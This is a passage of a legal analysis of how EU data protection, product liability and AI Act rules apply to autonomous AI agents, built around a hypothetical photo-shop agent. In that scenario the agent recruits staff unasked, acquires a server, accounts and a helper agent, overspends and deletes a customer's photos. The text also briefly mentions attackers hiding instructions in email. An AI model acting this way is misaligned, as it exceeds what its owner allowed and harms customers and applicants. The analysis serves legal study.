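# Limits of input-output legal framings for governing agentic AI systems

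## How AI agents work, and what an input-output legal rule is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own means and using tools with little human involvement. Tools are software that the agent can operate, such as email, a browser, a database or a payment service. Companies already use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write code and process invoices. In the European Union, the three laws that affect agents most directly are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of personal data; the Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for harm from defective products; and the AI Act, which governs AI systems as such.

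None of the three defines an AI agent. Some lawyers and engineers argue that this body of law suits systems that take an input and return an output, but fits badly when software works towards a goal for weeks. Others reply that the existing definitions already cover agents. Deciding which view is right requires some knowledge of what an agent does after it receives its goal.

### The agent loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text. On its own, the model returns text and stops. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of legal definitions of agentic AI, describes how an ordinary program turns the model into an agent by running it repeatedly and connecting its text to other software.

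1. The program gives the model the user's goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a plan, or the next part of one, together with a request to use a tool, for instance to search a supplier's catalogue for picture frames.
3. The program reads the request and carries it out through the tool.
4. The program adds the result to the record. The result might be a price list, an error message or a customer's reply.
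5. The model reads the longer record and revises the plan, and the round begins again until the agent reaches the goal or the program reaches a limit.

Engineers often call this a ReAct loop, short for "reason, act, observe". Osmond and Jego consider the agent autonomous because no person has to confirm the model's request before it is executed. Developers can require human approval for every action or only for some, such as large payments, so agents in practice range from closely supervised to almost unattended.

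The user of an ordinary program decides both what it should achieve and how. With an agent, the user keeps what Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call "goal autonomy" but hands over "solution autonomy", the choice of how to reach the goal. Employers do something similar with staff, and the law has long held employers responsible for what their staff do. Reed and colleagues think the comparison helps only up to a point, because an agent does not reach decisions as a person does. It may confuse correlation with causation or accept risks that its user would refuse, and its explanation of a decision may not match how it actually reached that decision. Regulation usually rests on the assumptions that the people responsible for an activity can foresee and control its risks, and delegating the means to an agent weakens both.

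### Thirty days in a photo-printing shop

In a hypothetical example of the loop, the owner of a photo-printing shop gives an agent a sales goal to reach within 30 days, along with email, a browser and a card with €5,000 on it.

- Day 3: the agent reads customers' order histories to forecast demand.
- Day 8: it opens an account with a supplier and spends €3,200 on stock that the shop cannot sell.
- Day 14: it ranks 60 applicants for a temporary job.
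- Day 20: it rents a server and starts a second agent, which comes from another firm.
- Day 26: it deletes a customer's family photos.

The owner chose the goal and the initial permissions (what the agent could technically read, change, spend or start), and the agent chose everything else.

These events depended on five properties of agents. The most familiar is planning. The agent chose to forecast demand and rank job applicants while working towards a sales target, though nobody had told it to do either. The second is action through tools, which lets agents carry out their plans outside the model, for example by charging the card or deleting photos. The third is persistence over time. The agent keeps its goal and its record from one day to the next, so a choice on day 26 can draw on something it stored on day 3.

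The shop's agent acquired resources as it worked. It began with email, a browser and a card, and by day 20 it also had a supplier account, a rented server and a helper. Osmond and Jego insist that an agent's behaviour stays within the instructions, permissions and surrounding code that its developer sets. That is true of the shop's agent, but permission to use a browser and a payment card is also permission to obtain further things, so a list of its tools on day 1 would have revealed little about what it could do on day 20. Reed and colleagues treat recruiting other AI systems and making payments as ordinary features of agentic AI.

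*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that supply agents, gives a slightly different list: planning, using external tools, carrying out intermediate steps unattended, changing the outside world, and adjusting to feedback. It does not list persistence and acquisition as separate traits. Both matter for legal analysis because a rule may fix what a system is, or what it can reach, as of a particular date.

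The remaining property is adaptation, and writers disagree about what changes when an agent adapts. Osmond and Jego point out that in a standard agent the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay frozen during use. The "memory" or "learning" that vendors and governments describe is stored text that the program retrieves and feeds back to the model. Osmond and Jego conclude that a duty to re-certify an agent because it has "learned" could apply to a system that has not changed at all. Their description is correct for the model but less convincing for the whole system, which also includes the stored text and the connected tools. Two copies of the shop's agent with identical weights, one with a fresh record and the other with 25 days of supplier emails and failed promotions, could easily act differently on the same request. Nannini and colleagues call this kind of change runtime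 behavioural drift, which happens as memory, feedback and new tools accumulate during use.

### How much work an agent can complete

The best-known evidence on whether an agent could do thirty days of unattended work comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the agent would complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on each task several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

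When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure, the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes. By 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, more than three full working days for a skilled person, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

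The figure measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The figure also doesn't mean that an agent can reliably complete tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

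Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, partly because models perceived screens poorly. If that ratio still held, the 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 16 and 41 minutes for an agent that works by looking at web pages. The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

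The agent's 30-day assignment at the photo shop is not necessarily a 30-day task, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of the agent's work in the shop is a series of short jobs under one goal, and a current system seems able to do each job on the list. Time horizons do not show whether an agent would pursue the goal sensibly for the whole month.

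### What makes a rule input-output

An input-output framing is a legal rule that applies to a single operation, output or release, rather than to a course of conduct over time. A speed limit is one example, since a single reading is enough to show whether a driver broke it. The EU's cap on lorry drivers' weekly driving time is not, because an inspector has to add up the week's driving to find a breach. Someone who examined only the supplier order of day 8 would see a purchase within the card's limit, and the rented server of day 20 would look just as ordinary. They would have to examine the whole sequence to see that the agent's spending, access and helpers grew throughout the month without anyone deciding that they should.

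Critics of current AI law often use language of this kind. Modulos' *Regulatory Challenges of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), for instance, describes controls built for "predictable input-output relationships" as inadequate for agents. Modulos sells AI compliance software, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Its paper also relies heavily on the idea that agents learn continuously, which Osmond and Jego reject.

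*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that uses its input to work out "how to generate outputs", which may be decisions, recommendations, content or predictions. This wording seems at first to support the critics, but the same sentence also refers to "varying levels of autonomy", possible "adaptiveness after deployment", and outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

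Much of this wording deliberately matches the definition in the Recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations on AI, for legal certainty and wide acceptance.

Osmond and Jego think that shared wording was inherited from an earlier kind of technology. They compared eleven texts that define or describe agent-like AI against technical documentation from six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. The eleven texts include the AI Act, the OECD's wording, the risk framework of NIST (the US standards body), and guidance from European and British data protection authorities. They also include government documents from Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales, an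 academic working paper and a bank's press release.

They report four recurring faults:

- Drafters describe text prediction in the vocabulary of human thought.
- Some texts, including a European Commission report, reserve the word "agentic" for groups of cooperating agents, although a single model with tools and a loop is enough.
- Autonomy appears as a sliding scale, when the loop is a change of structure.
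- Stored text passes for learning.

They claim that the OECD, NIST and AI Act definitions took shape when people understood AI mainly as a tool for predicting or classifying. Such a tool received an input and produced one output, which a person could review before acting on it. The drafters then kept these concepts, which do not fit an agent that takes a long series of actions, each depending on the result of the last.

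The account is plausible, but Osmond and Jego infer it from the texts and their timing and cite no drafting records. The AI Act is also the only binding legislation among the eleven. Its preamble is partly evidence against their account, since Recital 12 calls for a definition flexible enough to accommodate rapid technological change. Nannini and colleagues accordingly read the definition as a deliberate choice of functional language, which spares legislators from rewriting it whenever the architecture of AI systems changes. In its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission likewise warns against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

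There is a good case against calling the GDPR and the AI Act input-output rules. The GDPR defines processing as any operation or "set of operations" on personal data, so its wording covers more than isolated acts. The AI Act's phrase about influencing environments covers more than text on a screen. Nannini and colleagues argue that it captures what separates an agent from a chatbot, which is the power to change things through tools. They find that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. On their reading, "varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that ask before every step and agents that never ask, and "adaptiveness" covers accumulated memory. The last point is open to dispute, because *Recital 12* explains adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities", and a growing file of notes may or may not qualify. This matters little for coverage, since the Act says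 only that a system "may" be adaptive.

Whether the Act covers agents is a narrower question than whether its rules fit them. The definition determines whether the Act applies at all, while the duties that follow set the unit of judgement by specifying what a company has to assess and on which date. Nannini and colleagues find that agents fall squarely within the Act, but they still conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

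"Input-output framing" is therefore a thesis to test against each regime's operative rules. It gains support where each step satisfies the rule on its own but the sequence causes harm, or where the legally decisive moment comes before the choice that mattered. The thesis fails for any rule whose wording already covers the whole course of conduct.

### The three regimes

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and governs the processing of personal data. It applies mainly to the controller, whoever decides why and how the data is processed. A controller must settle its purposes by the time it collects the data, and the processing must remain lawful for as long as it continues. National data protection authorities can order a controller to stop and can impose fines, and people who suffer damage can claim compensation. In the photo shop, the regulation applies to the order histories, the job applications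 and the family photos.

Under product liability law, courts judge a product after someone has suffered harm. The revised directive of 2024 counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. Safety is usually judged as of the product's release, or as of a later date if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example through updates. A successful claimant receives compensation from the manufacturer without having to prove negligence. The unsellable stock and the deleted photos are the obvious losses to test against these rules.

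The AI Act judges an AI system largely by its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. It does most of its compliance work before the system reaches the market, although some duties, such as monitoring, continue afterwards. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties, and authorities can force a system off the market or fine companies that neglect these duties. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which most agents run, so an agent and its model can be regulated separately, with a different company responsible for each. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and the photo shop's agent was ranking job applicants on day 14, although the owner had asked it for sales.

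## Data protection: purposes, data access and automated decisions

The photo shop's agent came within the GDPR on day 3, when it opened the customers' order histories. The shop cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the agent chose to open them. Reed and colleagues reason that a company decides the means of processing when it lets software choose them. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, reasoning that whoever deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for it.

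Responsibility is therefore fairly clear, at least when one company runs the agent. Compliance is harder, because several GDPR duties require a controller to know in advance what it will do with the data.

### Purpose limitation and the order histories

Article 5(1)(b) allows a company to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids it to use the data later in ways incompatible with them. A purpose in this sense is narrower than a goal. Nannini and colleagues report that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes agentic AI as systems that fulfil goals rather than isolated tasks. An agent given the goal "sell more prints" could forecast demand or sell the customer list, which are different purposes with very different consequences for the customers.

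In January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations could set their purposes for processing data too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. The ICO wants a clear purpose for each stage of processing, including for information the agent collects while running.

Suppose that the shop had told its customers only that it would use their data to print and deliver orders. Forecasting demand is then a further use. Unless the customers consent or a law permits it, Article 6(4) requires the controller to judge whether the new use is compatible with the old one, taking at least five factors into account:

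- **The link between the purposes.** Planning stock from past orders is close to filling orders.
- **The context.** Customers would expect a shop to keep count of what it sells.
- **The nature of the data.** Paper sizes and quantities reveal little. An order for baptism cards may reveal religion, which the GDPR protects as a special category of data, along with health and some other subjects.
- **The consequences.** A forecast of total demand changes nothing for any one customer.
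- **The safeguards.** The shop could remove names before the agent reads the histories.

The forecast is probably compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. The GDPR also treats statistical uses as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, which would help a forecast that produces only totals.

The answer could change in the next round of the agent's loop. The agent might pick out customers who ordered baby photos last year and email them an offer for a first-birthday album. It would have the same goal, data and permissions, but it would now be drawing conclusions about particular families and acting on them, which few print shop customers would expect.

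Article 6(4) requires the controller to carry out the compatibility test, and Article 13(3) requires the controller to tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it. The shop's owner could do neither on day 3, because the agent made its plan and read the histories without stopping. The test can handle purposes that arise over time, which counts against calling it an input-output rule, but it only works if the agent pauses long enough for a person to notice the new purpose.

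Osmond and Jego think the ICO's worry about wide purposes rests on a misunderstanding. They argue that an agent stays within the instructions and permissions its developer sets, so its purpose can be too wide only if those are. In their view, if an agent reads more personal data than it needs, the developer has failed to restrict its access.

They are right about much of the remedy, and the ICO is closer to their view than they suggest. It warns about organisations that draft broad purposes, and it too recommends choosing an agent's tools and databases carefully. However, restricting what an agent can read does not control why it reads it, which is the concern of purpose limitation. The shop could not have prevented the birthday emails by closing off the order histories if the agent also needed them to handle reprints. The owner could have told the agent not to market to individuals, but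 an instruction, unlike a missing permission, does not make the act impossible.

Using an agent does not always introduce a new purpose for processing personal data. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the example of an agent that takes over from an employee who arranges business travel. If the agent consults the same services as the employee did, the processing is the same and the company needs no new legal basis. The example works because the employee already had a settled procedure, whereas the shop had no procedure for raising sales that an agent could take over.

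### Data minimisation when the agent decides what it needs

Under Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, a controller may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. In ordinary software, a developer decides which data is necessary when designing the database query, but an agent makes that decision again at every step, and wider access often improves its work.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access agents should have. Many wanted an organisation or user to choose at the outset what information an agent could access for a specific purpose, and some suggested widening access once the agent had proved itself. Others favoured wider access from the start, because context helps an agent perform well and personalise its results. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in the future.

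The AEPD applies minimisation to each operation as well as to the processing as a whole. When an agent answers emails, the step that checks a reply's grammar should not process the recipient's name, and the step that sends the reply needs the name but should not analyse the text. In another of its examples, a company wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list or ask the organiser about one name. The AEPD points out that a human assistant would face the same choice, and that in both cases the outcome depends on the instructions.

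Examining single operations reveals things that anyone who looked only at the final result would miss. The AEPD calls an agent's use of internet tools "de facto partial outputs", which can carry personal data out of the company without the user or the controller seeing them. If the shop's agent had uploaded the order histories to an online forecasting service, the customers' data would have left the shop, and the owner would have seen only a forecast. The AEPD suggests filters that inspect data passing between the agent's steps and out to third parties.

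Access controls do not stop an agent from inferring new facts from the data it already has. The ICO warns that an agent might infer sensitive information, such as someone's health, and use it in a decision even though its purpose does not involve such data. The organisation would then need an additional legal ground under Article 9, or technical measures that prevent the inference.

Data minimisation suits agents well because it applies to every step throughout the month. Its weakness is that it depends on the purpose. Most of a customer's history is unnecessary for printing and delivering orders, but almost all of it is necessary if the purpose is to increase sales.

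### Impact assessments and design duties

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the planned operations and their purposes, assess whether they are necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. On day 1 the shop's owner could have described a sales campaign that used order data, but would have had no reason to mention job applicants, because nobody knew the agent would start recruiting.

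The AEPD says that whether the use of an agent requires an impact assessment depends on the processing and the type of agent. If an assessment already exists, the AEPD says the company should review it when it adds an agent. Article 35(11) also requires a review, where necessary, when the risk changes. Ranking applicants on day 14 was clearly such a change, but nothing would have prompted a review unless the owner had arranged an alert.

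The AEPD also has doubts about checking agents in advance. It warns that audits and regression tests become fragile because the same input can lead over time to very different sequences of actions. It attributes this to poor control over an agent's sources, tools and memory rather than to anything inherent in agents, though it concedes that control is harder in a more complex system.

A more workable assessment would describe the limits on an agent instead of predicting its steps. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to exhaustively list the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such an inventory stays accurate only if the agent cannot go beyond what it lists. The shop's agent opened a supplier account on day 8 and rented a server on day 20, so an inventory made on day 1 would have included neither. Reed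 and colleagues argue that a policy of reviewing the agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that the controller must use technical means to keep the agent within what the controller expects.

Article 25 supports this by requiring controllers to build data protection into their systems, both when they choose the means of processing and during the processing. The AEPD's suggestions include a list of approved services, and human approval for unusual behaviour or irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletion. A company could also set the main stages of a task and leave the agent to work out the details within each, as a law firm might with the stages of a court case. If the shop's owner had written "forecast, order stock, advertise", the agent could not have moved on to recruitment unless the owner added a stage for it.

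The AEPD also describes a minimum security threshold called the "rule of 2". It originated in 2021 as a rule for running code in web browsers, and Meta and others later adapted it to agents. It concerns three capabilities:

1. handling information from sources that the company does not control, such as incoming email;
2. reaching sensitive information;
3. acting automatically, inside or outside the company.

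An agent that can read uncontrolled email, access sensitive records and act automatically should always have human supervision. An agent that reads uncontrolled email and can access sensitive records should not act without supervision. One that reads uncontrolled email and acts automatically should have no access to sensitive or personal data. One that accesses sensitive records and acts automatically should work only with information whose integrity the company can guarantee. The rule makes it harder for an attacker to extract private data by hiding instructions in an email.

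The photo shop broke this rule on the first day because its agent could read emails from strangers, open customer records and spend money. The owner could have fixed this by approving every payment and outgoing message, but the agent would then have lost most of its independence.

The AEPD acknowledges that the rule is a starting point focused on cybersecurity. An agent that ranked job applicants using only verified records could satisfy the rule and still treat the applicants unlawfully. The rule also describes an agent at one moment, so a company would have to reapply it whenever the agent gained a new tool or account.

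### Notice, access and erasure when an agent has a memory

When a company collects personal data, it has to tell people what it will use the data for, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. The AEPD notes that an agent often adds recipients, such as an outside provider that runs the language model, and that the company must tell people about them. If the company wrote its privacy notice before it had an agent, the notice is probably out of date.

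The GDPR also gives people the right to obtain a copy of their data and to have it corrected and, in many cases, deleted. The AEPD distinguishes between the data an agent accumulates in its working memory, which it uses to carry out tasks, and the data in its logs, which record what the agent and its components did. If a customer asked the shop for a copy of their data on day 25, that data might be in the order database, the agent's notes, the logs and the records of outside services. The ICO expects that complex information flows could make it harder to find everything held about one person.

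Deleting the customer's entry in the order database would not delete a summary that the agent had written about them. But because the agent's "memory" is stored text, the shop can search it and delete parts of it. The AEPD recommends preparing for this from the start by cataloguing the memory, setting expiry dates and keeping separate compartments for different tasks, cases and users. It also distinguishes switching off an agent's memory from telling the agent to disregard what it has stored, which leaves the data in place. The ICO thinks demand for personalisation could lead to personal data becoming embedded in the model itself, which would make deletion harder.

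Errors are also hard to remove. The ICO imagines a lettings company whose agent assesses a prospective tenant using incorrect information. If the agent had drawn on many sources and made inferences from them, the company might struggle to find the original error or undo its effects. The people the ICO consulted expected that one wrong fact in an agent's memory could affect many later decisions.

Logs let a company reconstruct what its agent did, which it may need to do to answer a complaint. But the AEPD warns that they can amount to intense surveillance of the employees who use the agent. If one language model serves several tasks, its logs can combine information about people from all of them. The AEPD therefore advises that the model keep almost none of the content it handles, and that the company keep separate logs for each kind of processing. The shop would still have to decide how long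 to keep the record of day 14, which it would need to explain the ranking to an applicant who complained.

### Which step is the decision?

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

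Suppose that on day 14 the shop's agent read the 60 applications, scored and ranked them, and invited the top five to meet the owner, who hired one. Although a human made the final choice, the shop may still have made solely automated decisions, depending on which step counts as "the decision".

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scored how likely a person was to repay a loan and gave the score to a bank, which refused the loan. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank was the one that refused the loan. A low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would risk circumventing Article 22 (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across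 Sectors*). The law firm TLT, in *SCHUFA case*, adds the practical reason that SCHUFA would otherwise not have had to explain its score, and the bank did not have the information to do so.

For the shop, this suggests that the answer differs between applicants. The owner met the top five and could judge them independently. No human considered the other 55, so the ranking decided the outcome for them. The shop would need someone to look at all 60 applications, with the power and willingness to change the order.

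SCHUFA differs from the shop's case because it involved two companies, and the Court was worried about a gap in legal protection between them. A shop that runs its own agent has all the information, so a court might see less need to treat an early step as the decision. This difference hardly helps the shop with the 55 people, because its agent also decided not to invite them. SCHUFA would matter more if a recruitment firm's agent had supplied the ranking and the shop had followed it.

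The other conditions are easier to apply. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with significant effects, and Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that recruitment agents trigger. None of the exceptions seems likely to apply. A person could read 60 applications in a day or two, so the shop would struggle to show that automated ranking was necessary for a contract. An applicant who feared losing the job could hardly consent freely.

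An agent also makes decisions that a human would otherwise have settled in advance with a rule. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a decision must involve some evaluation of personal information, and that a system does not make a decision if it merely applies a rule set by a human, such as a business's rule about which payment cards it accepts. On this approach, if the shop's owner had told the agent to reject anyone who could not work on Saturdays, the decision would have been the owner's. It would have been automated if the agent had worked out that Saturdays mattered and weighed each application accordingly. A company that lets an agent choose the means therefore brings more of its conduct within the rules on automated decisions.

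SCHUFA allows a court to consider earlier steps in a chain, but Article 22 still applies to one decision at a time. Of the relevant GDPR rules, it best fits the description "input-output". Over a month, an agent might offer a particular customer fewer discounts, answer their emails more slowly and steer them towards more expensive products. Each action may be too minor for Article 22 to apply, although the total effect could be considerable. The AEPD recognises that automated actions outside Article 22 can cause harm, for instance when an agent sends personal data by email. It expects controllers to deal with such actions through general risk management and by making certain actions reversible.

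### Explaining an agent's decision

People subject to such decisions are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the ruling as confirming that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions.

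The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that uses an agent therefore can't just send the applicant a copy of the log, though that would be the easiest response.

The shop could ask the agent to explain itself, but such explanations can be unreliable and might not reveal what the agent "actually applied". The judgment also suggests telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the outcome. To find out, the shop could alter one detail of an application, such as a year's experience, and run the ranking again. But the AEPD warns that small variations can lead an agent to take different steps each time. For a useful comparison, the shop would have to restore the agent's record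 and tools as they were on day 14, then run both versions many times. Few small businesses could do this unless their supplier had built in the means to do so.

### Changes to the law in the UK and the EU

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the two have begun to diverge. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

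A shop in the UK could therefore let an agent reject applicants, provided it told them about the decision and allowed them to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use special categories of data. These could easily apply in recruitment, for example if an applicant mentioned a disability and the agent took it into account.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision falls outside these rules only if a person reviews it before it takes effect, while it can still be changed, and has the authority and training to change it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. By the same reasoning, setting the sales goal and the permissions did not alone make the shop's owner meaningfully involved.

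The law firm Edwin Coe reports in *AI and recruitment* that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that many organisations use AI hiring tools without recognising the obligations that come with them. The draft guidance, published on 31 March 2026, will inform a code of practice on AI and automated decisions that the ICO must by law prepare. The UK has also relaxed purpose limitation. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) says that organisations now have significantly more freedom to reuse personal data for training and developing AI.

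On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which companies may make solely automated decisions. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would weaken the objection that the shop's owner had time to read 60 applications, although the shop would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary and provide the existing safeguards. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it can change the law.

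### Continuing duties and advance plans

The GDPR's rules on data quality and storage work well over time. A controller has to keep personal data accurate, protect it while holding it and delete it when it is no longer needed. These duties, like data minimisation and the design duty in Article 25, do not depend on predicting the steps an agent will take. If the agent stores a false note about a customer on day 12, the shop has a duty to correct it from that day on.

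The duties to specify purposes, inform people and assess risks were written for controllers that plan their processing in advance. Under the GDPR, a controller may change its plan but is expected to know about the change before the new processing begins. A company can do this by limiting an agent to purposes and data the company has already assessed, and requiring the agent to get approval before going beyond them. Existing technology allows this, but the agent loses some of the freedom that makes it useful.

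The pressure on companies to do this depends on enforcement. Reed and colleagues classify data protection as an outcome-based regime, in which the reason for a failure is in theory irrelevant. In practice, they argue, regulators are more lenient with companies that follow official guidance, and find it difficult to justify severe penalties for isolated failures when even good governance can only reduce risk. The result is closer to a demanding standard of diligence than to an absolute duty. A shop that had limited its agent, kept records and reviewed them could expect some leniency over a single unexpected use of its order histories. The owner in the example, who gave the agent a goal, a browser and a payment card and left it alone for a month, would have little evidence of diligence to show a regulator.

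## Product liability: defects, losses and proof

A shop that sets limits on its agent and keeps good records can expect some leniency from a data protection authority. Under product liability law, however, a manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if nobody was negligent. On day 26, the photo shop's agent deleted a customer's family photos. Suppose the shop got the agent through a subscription from a software company. The customer has no contract with that company, but she can claim compensation from it if she proves that the agent was defective and that the defect destroyed her photos.

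The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the rules for product liability claims and replaces a directive from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December under neither directive, because the 1985 directive covers only products released before that date. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

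Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some will almost certainly be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 countries, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve others, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had draft laws. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Germany has since finished. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software maker's article of 4 December, reports that the German law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October and that Austria still had only a ministry's draft.

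If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old rules.

### Software as a product

Article 4 of the new directive ends that dispute by listing software among products. Recital 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the pre-publication version with the full preamble, adds that this applies whether the software sits on the user's device or runs in the cloud as a subscription service. It names AI systems as an example and treats their providers as manufacturers, so the shop's agent is clearly a product.

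Information does not count as a product, and Recital 13 excludes the content of media files and e-books, as well as mere source code. This could make it hard to claim for bad advice from a chatbot, where the harm comes from the content of a text. The agent that deleted the photos is an easier case because it caused the loss by its own action, and the recital describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

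Free and open-source software also falls outside the directive if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into an agent and sells the agent is liable for defects in that software too.

An agent that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it deletes someone's photos in 2028. But under Recital 40, a substantially modified product counts as newly released from the time of the change. A substantial modification is, roughly, an unforeseen change in a product's performance, purpose or type that also alters its risks, and it can come from an update or from "the continuous learning of an AI system". A customer could therefore argue that an agent rebuilt around a new model in 2027 comes under the new rules.

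### Defects that appear after release

Where no law sets the required level of safety, whether a product is defective under Article 7 depends on the safety that the public at large may expect, not on what this particular customer expected. An agent that sold no prints would not be defective for that reason, because the test concerns safety rather than usefulness. Recital 31 also rules out escaping liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so a line in the terms of service about agents making mistakes would not protect the software company.

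Courts must take all the circumstances into account, and several of those listed in Article 7 concern what happens after release. One is the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features". Osmond and Jego's objection that agents do not really learn has less force here, because the wording also covers new features. The shop's agent gained a supplier account and a server during the month, and a court could treat these as new features whether or not the model had learned anything. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that follows.

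Courts also have to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with the product, as in a smart home. An agent with a browser can connect to almost any online service, so its manufacturer cannot know which ones it will use, but can foresee that some will return wrong information, lose files or contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The public may reasonably expect an agent to handle some of these problems.

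For agents, the rule on timing matters most. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, defectiveness is judged as of the moment the product leaves that control, and under Article 4 the ability to supply updates counts as control. A company that runs an agent in the cloud can change it at any time, so the agent stays under the company's control while the subscription lasts. A court could presumably judge the agent as it was on day 26, and would not have to go back to the company's pre-launch tests.

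Critics who say product law judges a product only as it was on the date of release are therefore mostly wrong about agents in the cloud. They are more accurate about an agent that the shop downloads and runs on its own computer, if the developer can no longer update it.

Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later, which favours manufacturers of a fast-moving technology. The customer cannot win just by showing that next year's version would not have affected her photos.

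### Can a plan be defective if every step is normal?

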